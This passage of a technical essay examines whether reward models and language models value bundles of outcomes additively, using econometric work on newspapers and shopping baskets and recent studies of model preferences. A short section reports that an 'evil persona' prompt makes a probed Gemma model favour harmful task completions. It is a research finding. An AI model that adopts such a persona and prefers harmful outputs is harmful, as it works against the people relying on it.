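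5. **Repeat over many prompts.** If wording adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, one double difference has a standard deviation of 2, and the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.2. Look at the individual prompts as well, since a strong positive interaction in some and a strong negative one in others would average to nothing.

6. **Run controls.** Make equally long edits that should not interact, such as a greeting and a change of font. If these also give −0.5 on average, the model has a general tendency towards substitution (an averaging backbone could well have one), and −0.5 is the baseline to compare against.

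7. **Ask people.** Collect choices between AB and A, and between B and neither, for the same responses. With the percentages used earlier, the human interaction is 2.45. The scores in step 4 predict that AB beats A 79% of the time and that B beats neither 65% of the time, compared with 95% and 62% among people. This model values B about right on its own and misses most of what it adds to A. If its score gaps are too large or too small everywhere, rescale them all by one factor, fitted on other comparisons, before judging the interaction.

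8. **Find the cause.** Compute $\delta$ from the embeddings of the four cells. If it is no larger than in the controls, the embedding barely encodes the combination, and new weights on a frozen backbone will not help much. If $\delta$ is clearly larger, refit the head with four-cell comparisons from some of the prompts and test it on the rest. Success there would mean that the original training data were at fault. If the refitted head gets this pair right but spoils others that it used to value correctly, the pairs probably share a direction in the embedding, as the shoes and drinks did.

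## Telling complementarity apart from correlated tastes

Many people who read a print newspaper also read its website. The two may be complements, each making the other more useful, or these people may just like news. Economists face this ambiguity whenever they infer values from purchases, because shoppers choose which goods to combine. Reward models have a similar problem, because most fit a single score to the choices of many annotators who may want different things.

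### The bundle term

Discrete choice econometrics is the statistical study of choices among a fixed set of options. Its standard tool, the random utility model, gives each option a utility that is partly common to everyone and partly random, and assumes that each person picks the option with the highest total. Gentzkow writes the choice between two goods, with at most one unit of each, as a choice among four options:

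$$u_\varnothing = 0, \qquad u_A = m_A - c\,p_A + t_A, \qquad u_B = m_B - c\,p_B + t_B, \qquad u_{AB} = u_A + u_B + \Gamma$$

Here $m_A$ is the average value of A, $p_A$ is its price, $c$ is the weight people give to a dollar, and $t_A$ is one person's taste for A. Rearranging the last equation gives $\Gamma = u_{AB} - u_A - u_B + u_\varnothing$, so the bundle term $\Gamma$ is the interaction between the two goods.

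Suppose the price of B rises slightly. If $\Gamma$ is zero, some people stop buying B, but nobody changes their mind about A. If $\Gamma$ is positive, some people were buying both goods even though neither was worth its price alone. Those who were close to buying nothing now drop both, so demand for A falls. If $\Gamma$ is negative, some people who were buying only B were almost indifferent between that and buying only A. They switch to A, so demand for A rises. An improvement in B has the same effects as a price cut, so the model can also be used for free goods, such as news websites.

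### Options compete, but goods need not

Options in a random utility model can only be substitutes. Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, show that if one option's utility rises and the others stay the same, no other option can gain share. Each person either keeps their choice or switches to the improved option, because their ranking of the other options has not changed.

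Feng and colleagues give the example of a shopper choosing among two Canon cameras and a Sony. A good review of one Canon might help sell the other by improving the brand's reputation. No random utility model can produce this effect by raising only the reviewed camera's utility. That includes the nested logit model, even though it can group cameras by brand. Feng and colleagues propose a wider class of choice models that allows the effect.

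Goods can still be complements when each bundle is treated as a separate option. Suppose buying nothing has a utility of 0, buying either good alone has a utility of −2, and $\Gamma$ is 4, so buying both also has a utility of 0. Under the many-option version of the Bradley-Terry rule, 44% of people buy both goods and 6% buy only B, so half of them buy B. If A improves by 1, the utilities of "A alone" and "both" each rise by 1. The share who buy only B falls to 3%, but the share who buy both rises to 64%, so total demand for B rises from 50% to 68%.

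### Print and online newspapers

In earlier models of bundles, the assumptions largely determined whether goods came out as substitutes, independent or complements, so the same data could yield any of the three conclusions. Gentzkow describes one family that in effect sets $\Gamma$ to minus infinity within each task a buyer has to cover, which makes all goods substitutes. Another sets it to zero, which makes them independent. A third estimates $\Gamma$ but leaves little or no room for correlated tastes, so goods that people often choose together come out as complements.

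In *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarity*, Gentzkow (2007) estimated both $\Gamma$ and the correlation in tastes for newspapers in Washington, DC, to find out whether the *Washington Post*'s free website, post.com, had drawn readers away from the print edition. The 2006 working paper describes the data, a survey that asked 16,179 adults between March 2000 and February 2003 which papers they had read in the last 24 hours and in the last five weekdays. The print *Post* had about 1.8 million readers a day, and post.com had about 406,000 in the area.

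| Last 24 hours | Did not read post.com | Read post.com |
|---|---|---|
| Did not read the print *Post* | 8,771 | 622 |
| Read the print *Post* | 5,829 | 877 |

Of the people who read the website, 59% also read the print edition, compared with 40% of everyone else. If all consumers had the same tastes apart from independent logistic noise for each option, these counts would determine the interaction:

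$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{AB}\,P_\varnothing}{P_A\,P_B} = \ln\frac{877 \times 8{,}771}{5{,}829 \times 622} \approx +0.75$$

So the raw data suggest complements, but educated people with high incomes were more likely to read each version. Controlling for characteristics such as age, education, income and occupation removed about two thirds of the correlation between reading the two.

To find out what the remaining third meant, Gentzkow used variables that should make the website more attractive without affecting the print edition: internet access at work, a fast connection at home, and use of the internet for work or education. In an ordinary regression, people who had read post.com during the week were 5 percentage points more likely to have read the print *Post*. When the regression used only the differences in online reading that these variables predicted, the sign reversed, and reading post.com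 lowered the chance of reading print by 41 points. Gentzkow warns against taking the size of this estimate literally, because a straight-line model fits probabilities poorly.

The full model covers the print *Post*, post.com and the rival *Washington Times*. Each person's taste for each paper stays fixed over the week, and these tastes can be correlated in any way. The model also includes shocks, such as major news stories, that make every paper more attractive. According to the estimates, these shocks occur on about 4.5% of days.

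With these features, the estimate of $\Gamma$ for the *Post* and its website was −1.29, with a standard error of 0.23. For a person with given tastes on a given day, reading the website therefore multiplied the odds of reading print by about 0.28 ($e^{-1.29}$). The table shows how the estimated effect of the website depends on which differences between people the model includes.

| Differences between consumers in the model | Effect of post.com on daily print readers | Effect on yearly print profit |
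|---|---|---|
| Independent noise only | +51,897 | +$10.6 million |
| Also measured characteristics | +25,655 | +$5.2 million |
| Also unmeasured, correlated tastes | −26,822 | −$5.5 million |

Controlling for a rich set of measured characteristics halved the apparent benefit to the print edition, but its sign changed only when the analysis also accounted for unmeasured tastes. The same survey thus supports opposite conclusions depending on whether those tastes are included.

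Even so, the loss was only about 1.5% of print readers, much less than one might expect from $\Gamma$. In a simulation without post.com, 27% of the people who had read the website alone read the print *Post* instead, and 69% read none of the three papers. A strong interaction can have little effect on total demand if few people are close to switching.

### What separates taste from complementarity

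The problem is hard because the two-good model has more unknowns than the choice shares can determine. The shares of people who choose A alone, B alone, both and neither add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the two average values, the weight on a dollar, $\Gamma$, and the correlation between the two tastes. Price changes can determine the weight on a dollar, but the website was always free, so Gentzkow instead assumed that the *Post* had set its print price to maximise profit. Total demand for each good then determines the average values. That leaves only one number, the share who choose both goods, for estimating both $\Gamma$ and the correlation.

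Suppose half of the population reads both newspapers and half reads neither. The papers may be complements, each worthless without the other, or tastes may be correlated, with half the population liking news and half not. A larger survey of the same kind could not distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same shares of people reading both papers, only the first, only the second, and neither.

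One remedy is to use a variable that affects the utility of only one good and doesn't affect $\Gamma$. Observing the four shares at a second value of this variable adds three numbers but only one unknown. If people who get internet access at work read both the website and the print paper more, the two are complements. If their print reading doesn't change, a shared taste for news explains why people read both.

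This argument fails if the variable is related to taste. For example, people who like reading may end up in office jobs with internet access. Gentzkow added detailed controls for industry and occupation, and the effect on print changed only from −41 to −46 points. The estimates from the different variables also did not differ significantly in a standard test, though this test would not detect a bias they all share. The survey had no variable that affected one print paper but not the other, so its estimates for the *Post* and the *Times* are less reliable.

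Observing the same person repeatedly also helps. Suppose someone reads each paper on half of all days. If the papers do not interact and the day-to-day variation is independent, this person reads both on a quarter of days. A higher share suggests complements, because the person tends to read both or neither, and a lower share suggests substitutes, because the person alternates. How much someone likes news in general no longer matters, since it is the same every day. With two observations per person, the number of independent shares rises from 3 to 15. Gentzkow had less data than this, only the last day plus a summary of the week. A major news event can still raise reading of both papers on the same day, so Gentzkow's model needed both the repeated observations and the internet variables.

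Goods missing from the data can also change the estimate. In one of Gentzkow's examples, watching CNN makes people want the print *Post* and makes the website pointless, while the two versions of the *Post* have no direct effect on each other. If the survey doesn't ask about CNN, the two versions look like strong substitutes. That estimate is right for predicting the effect of a price change when CNN is available, but it depends on how each version interacts with CNN.

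### Fewer assumptions, weaker answers

Gentzkow assumes that tastes and noise follow particular distributions, such as the normal distribution, and acknowledges that the estimates depend more on these assumptions than they would with richer data. Researchers have since tried to do without such assumptions.

Wang (2023), in *Testing and Identifying Substitution and Complementarity Patterns*, compares people's choices across periods. The only restriction on their shocks is that the distribution stays the same over time. Fixed tastes can have any distribution and can be related to prices or other observed characteristics. At least one variable must affect the value of a good without affecting the interaction. Under these conditions, the data can identify the sign of $\Gamma$ and bound its size. Finding its exact value requires further conditions, including observed characteristics that vary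 very widely. Wang also derives a test for complementarity that doesn't require estimating the model.

*Semiparametric Discrete Choice Models for Bundles* (Ouyang and Yang, 2024) estimates exactly how observed characteristics affect utility, up to an overall scale, while allowing any correlation between unobserved tastes. The method compares two people who match on everything that affects B and the bundle term but differ in something that affects A. Unobserved tastes must be unrelated to the observed characteristics, at least when there is only one observation per person. Matches also become scarce as the number of characteristics grows.

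Both approaches are harder if $\Gamma$ differs between people for unobserved reasons. Wang describes work by Allen and Rehbeck that puts bounds on the fraction of people for whom two goods are complements, and extends it to weaker assumptions. Dunker, Hoderlein and Kaido (2022), in *Nonparametric Identification of Random Coefficients in Endogenous and Heterogeneous Aggregate Demand Models*, also let the bundle term vary between individuals. They use data on whole markets and point out that each product's market share is no longer the right quantity to explain. Two markets can sell the same amounts of A and B even if very different numbers of people buy both.

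Tastes can also change over time, which weakens the argument from repeated choices. *Bundle Choice Model with Endogenous Regressors* (Sun, 2024) models the correlation between tastes with a few hidden factors whose influence can vary from one period to the next. Sun applied the model to purchases of sugary soft drinks, diet drinks, carbonated water, milk drinks and salty snacks. Sugary drinks were independent of milk drinks but complements to salty snacks, so a tax on sugary drinks would slightly reduce snack purchases too.

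### Baskets with thousands of items

These methods handle a few goods at a time. A store with 5,590 items has 15.6 million pairs, far too many to estimate each interaction separately. Ruiz, Athey and Blei (2017), in *SHOPPER*, give each item two learned vectors instead. The attribute vector $z_j$ describes item $j$ when it is already in the basket, and the interaction vector $\rho_c$ describes which attributes make people want to add item $c$. With $n$ items in the basket, the utility of adding $c$ is

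$$U_c = \psi_c + \rho_c \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{basket}} z_j + \text{noise}$$

where $\psi_c$ includes the item's popularity, the customer's preferences, the price and the season. If $\rho_c \cdot z_j$ is positive, having $j$ in the basket makes $c$ more attractive. The basket enters as an average of separate item vectors, which would leave a reward model with one fixed set of weights no freedom to value particular pairs. SHOPPER can do so because the weights $\rho_c$ change with the item under consideration. With 100 numbers in each vector, about 1.1 million numbers determine all the pairwise interactions.

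Price changes help distinguish complementarity from correlated tastes. As Ruiz and colleagues explain, people often buy baby formula and diapers together, but a shortage of formula does not make anyone want fewer diapers. Fitting the model therefore requires prices that change often. It also requires controls for the season, because a store may discount candy at Halloween, when demand is high anyway.

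Ruiz and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where they knew which items were complements. New parents liked both coffee and diapers but decided on each separately, while every customer bought either hot dogs with buns or taco shells with seasoning. A model that considered one item at a time did not account for the fact that expensive taco shells make the seasoning less useful. In one example, it gave the seasoning a 17% chance of being the first purchase. A version that also looked one purchase ahead gave it 6%, and it predicted purchases better when the researchers changed the prices.

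The real data came from a grocery chain and contained 570,878 baskets from 3,206 customers over 97 weeks. With items grouped into 374 categories, the typical probability SHOPPER gave to held-out purchases was about 21% higher than that of the best competing model, which used customers' preferences but no interactions. The advantage was about 52% for purchases priced more than 15% above or below the month's average. Some of that gain comes from SHOPPER's use of prices, which the competing model ignored, so it does not measure the value of the interactions alone.

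The highest complementarity scores between individual items look sensible. The top matches for hot dog buns were packs of frankfurters, and those for taco tortillas were packets of taco seasoning. But to save computation, Ruiz and colleagues fitted this larger model without the look-ahead step, which their simulation had shown matters for complements. They also found substitutes hard to detect directly, because most pairs of items rarely appear in the same basket whether or not they are substitutes. So they looked for items with similar effects on the rest of the basket, such as two brands of mustard.

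SHOPPER can represent three items as going together only if each pair is also complementary, which makes guacamole a difficult case. Rodrigues (2026), in *Consumer Choice over Shopping Baskets*, notes that people buy avocados, red onions and limes together to make it but otherwise rarely buy them in pairs. Rodrigues attributes this to the combinations that shoppers consider, which can link purchases in ways other than complementarity and substitution.

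Rodrigues estimates demand for almost 30,000 goods in Portuguese supermarkets, using a utility function that multiplies quantities of different goods together so that any pair can be complements or substitutes. The data were anonymous, so Rodrigues could not follow individual customers. The model predicts how the price of one good affects demand for another from how often the two are bought together, after adjusting for popularity and basket size. It uses the response of sales to prices to determine how joint purchases translate into price effects, so joint purchases alone do not count as complementarity. Rodrigues used the model mainly to estimate mark-ups, so the paper is stronger evidence that such models can run at this scale than that they identify complements correctly.

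### Annotators pooled into one model

Pooling different annotators' choices between responses can also produce an interaction that no annotator has. In the previous section, win rates of 95% and 62% gave an interaction of 2.45. Suppose that pharmacists value the correct unit in a drug dose at 2.94 log-odds and lay annotators value it at 0.49, whether or not the number is correct. If pharmacists judge all the responses with the correct number and lay annotators judge the rest, the correct unit wins 95% of the time when the number is correct and 62% when it is wrong. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices again gives an interaction of 2.45, although every annotator's interaction is zero.

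Assigning annotators at random removes this particular error, but pooling can still cause another. Let A be a joke and B a list of citations. Half of the annotators value a joke at 3 and citations at −1, and the other half value them the other way round. Their values are additive, so everyone values a response with both at 2. Suppose each kind of response competes only with a response that has neither:

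- A joke alone wins 95% of the time in one group and 27% in the other, so it wins 61% overall, which is 0.45 log-odds. The same goes for citations alone.
- A response with both wins 88% of the time in each group, which is 2.00 log-odds.

The pooled interaction is 2.00 − 0.45 − 0.45 = +1.10. The joke and the citations look like complements because annotators disagree about each one alone, while they all moderately like the bundle.

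If one group instead values both outcomes at 3 and the other values both at −1, each outcome alone still wins 61% of the time. But the bundle now wins only 56% of the time, and the interaction is −0.67. People who like both outcomes already choose a response with just one of them almost every time, so adding the second gains few extra votes from them.

The size of the error depends on which comparisons the data contain. The table assumes that the reward model's head can represent the interaction and that the same random mix of annotators judges every kind of pair.

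| Comparisons in the data | Opposite tastes | Shared tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Each response against one with neither outcome | +1.10 | −0.67 |
| Random pairs, with each outcome in a tenth of responses | +0.77 | −0.53 |
| Equal numbers of all six kinds of pair | 0 | 0 |

The last row is exactly zero for any mix of annotators with additive values. For a given annotator, citations add the same amount with or without a joke, so the pooled win rate of "both" over "joke" equals that of "citations" over "neither". The same argument holds for adding a joke. When the data contain each of these comparisons equally often, the errors cancel. Ordinary preference data are far from this balance, and collecting more of it makes the wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

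A Bradley-Terry model requires the gap from "neither" to "joke" and the gap from "joke" to "both" to add up to the direct gap from "neither" to "both". With opposite tastes, the first two pooled gaps are 0.45 each, but the direct gap is 2.00. A mismatch like this suggests that the data mix people with different values, though it could also mean that the logistic rule is wrong.

The pair of comparisons recommended in the previous section, here "both" against "joke" and "citations" against "neither", also guards against being misled by pooled judgements. If the same random mix of annotators judges both comparisons and the win rates differ by more than chance would explain, the value of citations must depend on the presence of the joke for at least some annotators. Equal win rates are less informative, because complementarity for some annotators can cancel substitution for others. Repeated judgements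 from each annotator would help to tell these cases apart, as they do for newspaper readers. A reward model adapted to individuals would also need them.

Gentzkow's readers chose their own bundles, so a shared taste for news made the newspapers look like complements. In the example above, shared tastes make outcomes look like substitutes because annotators judge bundles that someone else put together. Pooling therefore doesn't always exaggerate complementarity. Reward model researchers can also add or remove an outcome by editing the response, which is easier than looking for something that happens to affect only one newspaper, as Gentzkow had to do with internet access at work.

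The analogy is closer when preference data come from people's own conversations with a chatbot. A user who cares about citations may ask for them in the prompt and then compare two responses that both have them. The user's tastes then affect both which bundles appear in the data and which response wins.

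## Tests of whether language models' values add across outcomes

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a trained reward model with a linear head scores a bundle of outcomes as the sum of its parts' scores. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which language models choose between outcomes. These experiments avoid one problem with pooled annotators, since researchers can ask a single model about A, B, and A and B together as often as they like.

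### Two tasks in a row

In the most direct test, an independent researcher had GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 choose between tasks. Some choices were between single tasks and others between sequences, such as A followed by B or C followed by D. The models never carried out the tasks. Ten of the twelve tasks came from tests that Anthropic had published for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Five were its favourites, such as writing a short philosophical poem, and five were its least favourite, such as planning to sabotage nuclear power plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The researcher fitted one Bradley-Terry model to the choices between single tasks and another to the choices between sequences.

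If values add, the rating of a two-task sequence should equal the sum of the two tasks' ratings. The sums correlated clearly, but far from perfectly, with the sequences' ratings. For GPT-5 mini, a straight line fitted to the sums and sequence ratings predicted ratings that were too low for sequences of the most disliked tasks and too high for sequences of more neutral ones.

Two terrible tasks were less bad together than the line predicted. A plan with one catastrophic task may already be unacceptable, so adding a second makes it only a little worse. If each task were worth −8 alone and the two were worth −9 together, the interaction would be +7. A positive interaction is complementarity by definition, even though neither task makes the other more appealing. But the departure from the line may also come from the fit, because when an option loses almost every comparison, it is hard to estimate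 how far below the others it is.

Haiku's ratings had a different oddity. "Do nothing" ranked below many of the single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. Let $r$ be a rating relative to "Do nothing" in the same fit. Then $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are positive and $r(AB)$ is negative, so

$$r(AB) - r(A) - r(B) < 0$$

The interaction is negative in any units, as it was for the two tablet instructions. This is firmer evidence against additivity than GPT-5 mini's bend, because it depends only on signs. The result is still strange, since there is no obvious reason for a language model to choose to write one poem but not two. The model may interpret "do nothing" differently next to a list of two-part instructions than next to a single task. A better test would include "nothing", "one task" and "two tasks" in the same set of options.

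When the models answered in free text instead of a fixed format, each task's rating kept its sign but sometimes changed substantially in size. Both models also often refused to choose between disliked tasks in free text. The researcher tested sequences only in the fixed format, so we don't know whether the departures from additivity would appear in other formats.

The correlation is weak evidence for additivity. Five of the twelve tasks were chosen because a similar model liked them and five because it disliked them, so the ratings were bound to spread widely. If the single ratings had a standard deviation of 3 and the interactions had a standard deviation of 2, the sums would still correlate with the joint ratings at 0.90.

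### Two fits and two scales

Even a perfect correlation would not establish additivity, because each Bradley-Terry fit has its own zero and may have its own unit. Additive values would produce joint ratings of the form

$$r_2(AB) = k\,[r_1(A) + r_1(B)] + c$$

where $r_1$ is the rating in the single-task fit, $r_2$ is the rating in the sequence fit, $k$ is the ratio of their units and $c$ is the shift between their zeros. A correlation ignores both $k$ and $c$. If a model valued every sequence at the average of its parts, the correlation would be 1 with $k = 1/2$, although every pair of liked tasks would then be substitutes. The correlation would also be 1 if every pair had an interaction of −4, because that would only change $c$. Using "Do nothing" as a common reference can fix the zero but not the unit.

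The unit can change for trivial reasons. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the way a language model usually picks its next token is exactly a random utility model. The utilities are the model's scores for the tokens, called logits, and the temperature setting controls the noise. Halving the temperature doubles every gap in log-odds without changing what the language model prefers.

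Even at a fixed temperature, the measured strength of a preference can depend on which other options are offered. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently, but adding a plainly worse third option could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Changing an option's position on the menu could also change its value. These shifts are a problem for measuring interactions, because an interaction is a difference between strengths of preference.

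*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a language model's answers to several types of question about a person's preferences fit a single set of dollar values for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. It finds that they do not. The test lets an item's value depend on its features in any way, but it assumes that the value of the item and the payment add. That assumption may be wrong, or different types of question may elicit different values. Either problem would make it risky to use money as a common unit for comparing a bundle with its parts.

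Using only the sequences avoids the need to compare fits. Twelve possible first tasks and twelve possible second tasks form a table, to which the double cancellation test from conjoint measurement applies. A simpler test is to check whether replacing one task with a better one improves the sequence, whatever the other task is.

How a test combines the outcomes also matters. Nebel (2023) argues in *The Sum of Well-Being* that adding well-being makes sense only if the things that have it can be joined in some natural way that behaves like addition. Lengths meet this condition because we can lay rods end to end. Nebel considers joining periods within a life, joining whole lives, and linking propositions with "and". "A followed by B" resembles joining periods within a life, while "A and B are both true" links propositions. Writing a report and then deleting it differs from deleting a report and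 then writing one, but "and" ignores order. Values could therefore add for outcomes that both hold without adding for tasks done in sequence.

### Coherent preferences over single outcomes

Much larger studies have examined outcomes one at a time. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They fitted a version of Thurstone's model, in which each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. Larger language models had more coherent preferences, and in the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

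This shows that the preferences fit a ranking, which is not enough to determine interactions. The fit gives each outcome its own number, and no formula relates the numbers for a parrot and a cage to the number for both together. The question also leaves unclear whether choosing A means that B does not happen. If a model treats B as possible anyway, its value for A already includes part of the interaction between A and B. Critics raised this ambiguity, and one of the researchers replied that adding "and the other does not happen" describes different states of the world, so the utilities need not stay the same.

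Mazeika and colleagues also test whether the models value a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. This expected utility property is different from additivity, because a lottery between a left shoe and a right shoe never delivers the pair. With the earlier values, the lottery is worth 1 whether the pair is worth 2 or 10.

Lotteries can still reveal an interaction if the prizes include the bundle. Compare a coin flip between both outcomes and neither with a coin flip between A alone and B alone. Under expected utility, the first is better exactly when

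$$\frac{v(AB) + v(\varnothing)}{2} > \frac{v(A) + v(B)}{2}$$

which means that the interaction is positive. For the shoes the two lotteries are worth 5 and 1, and for the drinks they are worth 3.5 and 5.5. The choice reveals the sign of the interaction without requiring ratings from two fits, though the scale is now the one that governs choices under risk, which may differ from the log-odds scale.

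### Linear probes of preference

Mazeika and colleagues report that language models represent such utilities internally. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe that closely resembles a linear reward head on a frozen backbone. They first estimated a model's utilities for 6,000 tasks from its choices, then trained the probe to predict each utility from the model's hidden state at the end of the task prompt. They used 4,000 tasks for training, another 1,000 to choose the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights, and the rest for testing.

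| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on topics left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A probe might achieve this just by recognising what a task is about. To test this, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that encodes the content of a text. This probe predicted the utilities less well than either of the other two, so the language models' hidden states contained useful information about their preferences that the encoder did not provide.

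We cannot tell from these correlations whether the probe values bundles correctly. It learned from individual tasks, and as with the product coordinate for the shoes, it could predict single outcomes well and still give the pair any value. Ordinary prediction errors would also make a single interaction hard to measure. With a correlation of 0.943, the standard deviation of the error is about a third of the standard deviation of the utilities. An interaction combines four scores, so if their errors are independent, its error is twice as large, or about two thirds of the utilities' standard deviation. For Gemma, the interaction's error is as large as the utilities' standard deviation. Four versions of the same text would probably share some of their errors, which would cancel, but we cannot estimate how much from a correlation over unrelated tasks.

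A test that Gilg and colleagues ran for another purpose is more informative about interactions. They paired each of 500 harmful tasks with a harmless version on the same topic, and inserted a response that carried out each task. They compared the probe's scores when Gemma was in its usual assistant role with its scores when a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona.

| Source of the embedding | Harmful minus harmless, assistant | Harmful minus harmless, evil persona | Interaction |
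|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | −4.52 | +1.15 | +5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | +2.22 |

The last column is the second difference minus the first. An additive score would give zero, because harmfulness would count the same under both personas. With the same probe weights, harmfulness lowers the score under one persona and raises it under the other. This is possible because Gemma processes the persona prompt and the response together. The probe was trained only on the assistant's preferences, so it did not learn to reverse the sign from training. This is good evidence that a linear head on a joint embedding can express large interactions in practice.

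The experiment is weaker evidence that the interactions have the right size. When Gilg and colleagues used the same probe to predict the evil persona's utilities across ordinary test tasks, the correlation was only 0.243. This is higher than the correlation with the assistant's utilities (−0.146), but it leaves about 94% of the variance unexplained. The persona is also a context that changes the value of harm, not a second outcome valued alongside it. The same mechanism could work for two outcomes, but this experiment did not test a pair.

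In Gemma, the probe's direction can also control choices. Adding it to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99% across the range of steering strengths. But Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that removing this direction barely changed the model's ordinary choices, and that steering had no effect in the larger Qwen model. The probe therefore captures at most part of how a model chooses, and the value of a bundle could depend on the part it misses.

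### Experiences and their zero point

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren, Li and colleagues apply the approach to what they call experiences. They showed each model two transcripts as if it had taken part in both conversations and asked which had made it happier or less sad. For twelve models with public weights, two linear heads predicted the mean and standard deviation of each experience's utility from the last token's hidden state. According to Williams, the heads predicted 82.9% of preferences correctly, compared with 84.6% for the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

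The small gap shows that a linear head loses little on single experiences. Interactions could still be large, because neither method has to value two experiences together to predict these choices. Even on data that include bundles, comparing accuracy can fail to reveal an interaction, as in the earlier example where both models scored 76.8%.

The study also reports a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. On the Center for AI Safety's scale, positive personal reflection scores +2.30, doing tedious tasks −0.33, and a user's attempt to break the model's safety rules −1.63. Choices between single experiences cannot locate this zero, because adding a constant to every utility leaves the choices unchanged. Locating it requires other data, such as direct ratings with a neutral midpoint or comparisons of bundles.

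Using bundles to find the zero would usually mean assuming that values add. If the values of A and B, measured from a zero point $z$, add up to the value of the bundle, then

$$u(AB) - z = [u(A) - z] + [u(B) - z], \qquad z = u(A) + u(B) - u(AB)$$

If A and B interact, this formula gives the true zero minus the interaction. On a scale where having nothing is worth 20, the formula gives a zero of 21 + 21 − 30 = 12 for the shoes and 26 + 25 − 27 = 24 for the drinks. Substitutes such as the drinks therefore raise the estimated zero, which makes mildly good things look harmful. With a zero of 24, for example, a left shoe worth 21 would look bad.

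The same formula can test whether values add. If many different pairs implied the same zero, that would support additivity, though it wouldn't rule out an interaction common to all the pairs. Variation in the estimates beyond what noise would explain would count against additivity.

Williams reports that Ren and colleagues compared bundles, and that the results suggested that the sizes of utilities mattered, not just their order. That kind of inference also tends to rely on additivity. If a model prefers A with D to B with C, additive values imply that A exceeds B by more than C exceeds D. If outcomes interact, the model might have that preference because A and D go well together. If the zero point comes from similar comparisons, an additive model's good fit to them is evidence for additivity only to the extent that the model could have fit badly.

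### More work, more lives and more money

Several studies vary the amount of one thing instead of combining different things. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between $n$ and $2n$ items of the same task, then had them do what they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models tended to choose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

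Choices between versions of a task with $n$ and $2n$ items can also reveal whether each extra item adds less value. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing the longer version equal $V(2n) - V(n)$, where $V(n)$ is the value of $n$ items. If every item is worth the same amount $v$, the log-odds equal $nv$, so they double when $n$ doubles. If value grows with the logarithm of $n$, the log-odds are the same for every $n$. Wang and colleagues fitted curves that can distinguish these cases, but their summary measure averages each curve over task length. The average shows whether a model tends to choose more of a task, but not how fast the value of extra items changes.

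Their analysis of questions assumes that the effects of features add. Language models chose which of two questions to answer, and a Bradley-Terry model estimated separate coefficients for each of 15 features, holding the others constant. A high chance that the honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points, or 1.78 log-odds. A high potential for a helpful answer raised it by 204 points. The Bradley-Terry model therefore lowers the score of a question with both features by 106 points, even if language models avoid unwelcome truths less when the answer could help a great deal.

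The utility added by each additional life saved diminishes sharply. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a DeepSeek model's top three outcomes in a list about saving people and animals were saving 60 humans, with a utility of 3.23, then saving 60 giraffes, then saving one human. If each human life added the same amount, saving one human rather than nobody would add only 1/59 of the utility gap between saving one and saving 60. Even if that gap were 4, saving one human would add less than 0.07. Any animal rescue that scored more than 0.07 below saving one human would then be worse than saving nobody.

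This doesn't mean the model regards the sixtieth life as nearly worthless, because the utilities come from how reliably it chooses one option over another. A model that always preferred more lives could choose 61 over 60 as reliably as 2 over 1, and its utilities wouldn't measure how much it valued each life.

Strongly diminishing utilities also make exchange rates sensitive to small differences in utility. Mazeika and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Suppose utility rises by 0.5 each time the number of lives grows tenfold. If a model's utility for saving any number of Japanese people is 0.5 higher than for saving the same number of Americans, the implied exchange rate is ten to one. If the gap is 1, the rate is a hundred to one. One of the researchers later said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer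 to one to one.

Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested avoided risk with money, though to different degrees. This would be explained if the models valued each extra dollar less than the last, because losing a dollar would then matter more than gaining one. But the investments came with an explicit standard deviation, and a model might have learned that a high one is bad.

None of these results shows how two different outcomes interact, because lives and money could each have diminishing value and their values could still add, as with the coffee and socks earlier.

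### Choosing between whole lives

A life story combines many outcomes in one text, so it is closer to the responses that reward models score. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The lives differed in characteristics such as income, longevity and working conditions. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

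In one story, a woman named Mia tours with her family's folk band. The text has a slot for her annual income, so researchers can change her income without changing the rest of her life. To estimate an interaction, they would also need to vary another detail, such as how long she lives, and check whether extra income matters more in a longer life.

We can't estimate this interaction, or rule it out, from GPT-5.4's success at predicting choices. Suppose people value a life at its length times how good each year is. A 60-year life is worth 60 at the lower income and 72 at the higher one, while an 80-year life is worth 80 or 96. The interaction between income and longevity is +4, because the higher income adds 16 to the value of the longer life and 12 to that of the shorter one. Taking logarithms of these values removes the interaction but doesn't change the ranking of the four lives. GPT-5.4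 and a person could therefore make the same choices even if their values had different interactions.

### From a model's choices to a reward model's scores

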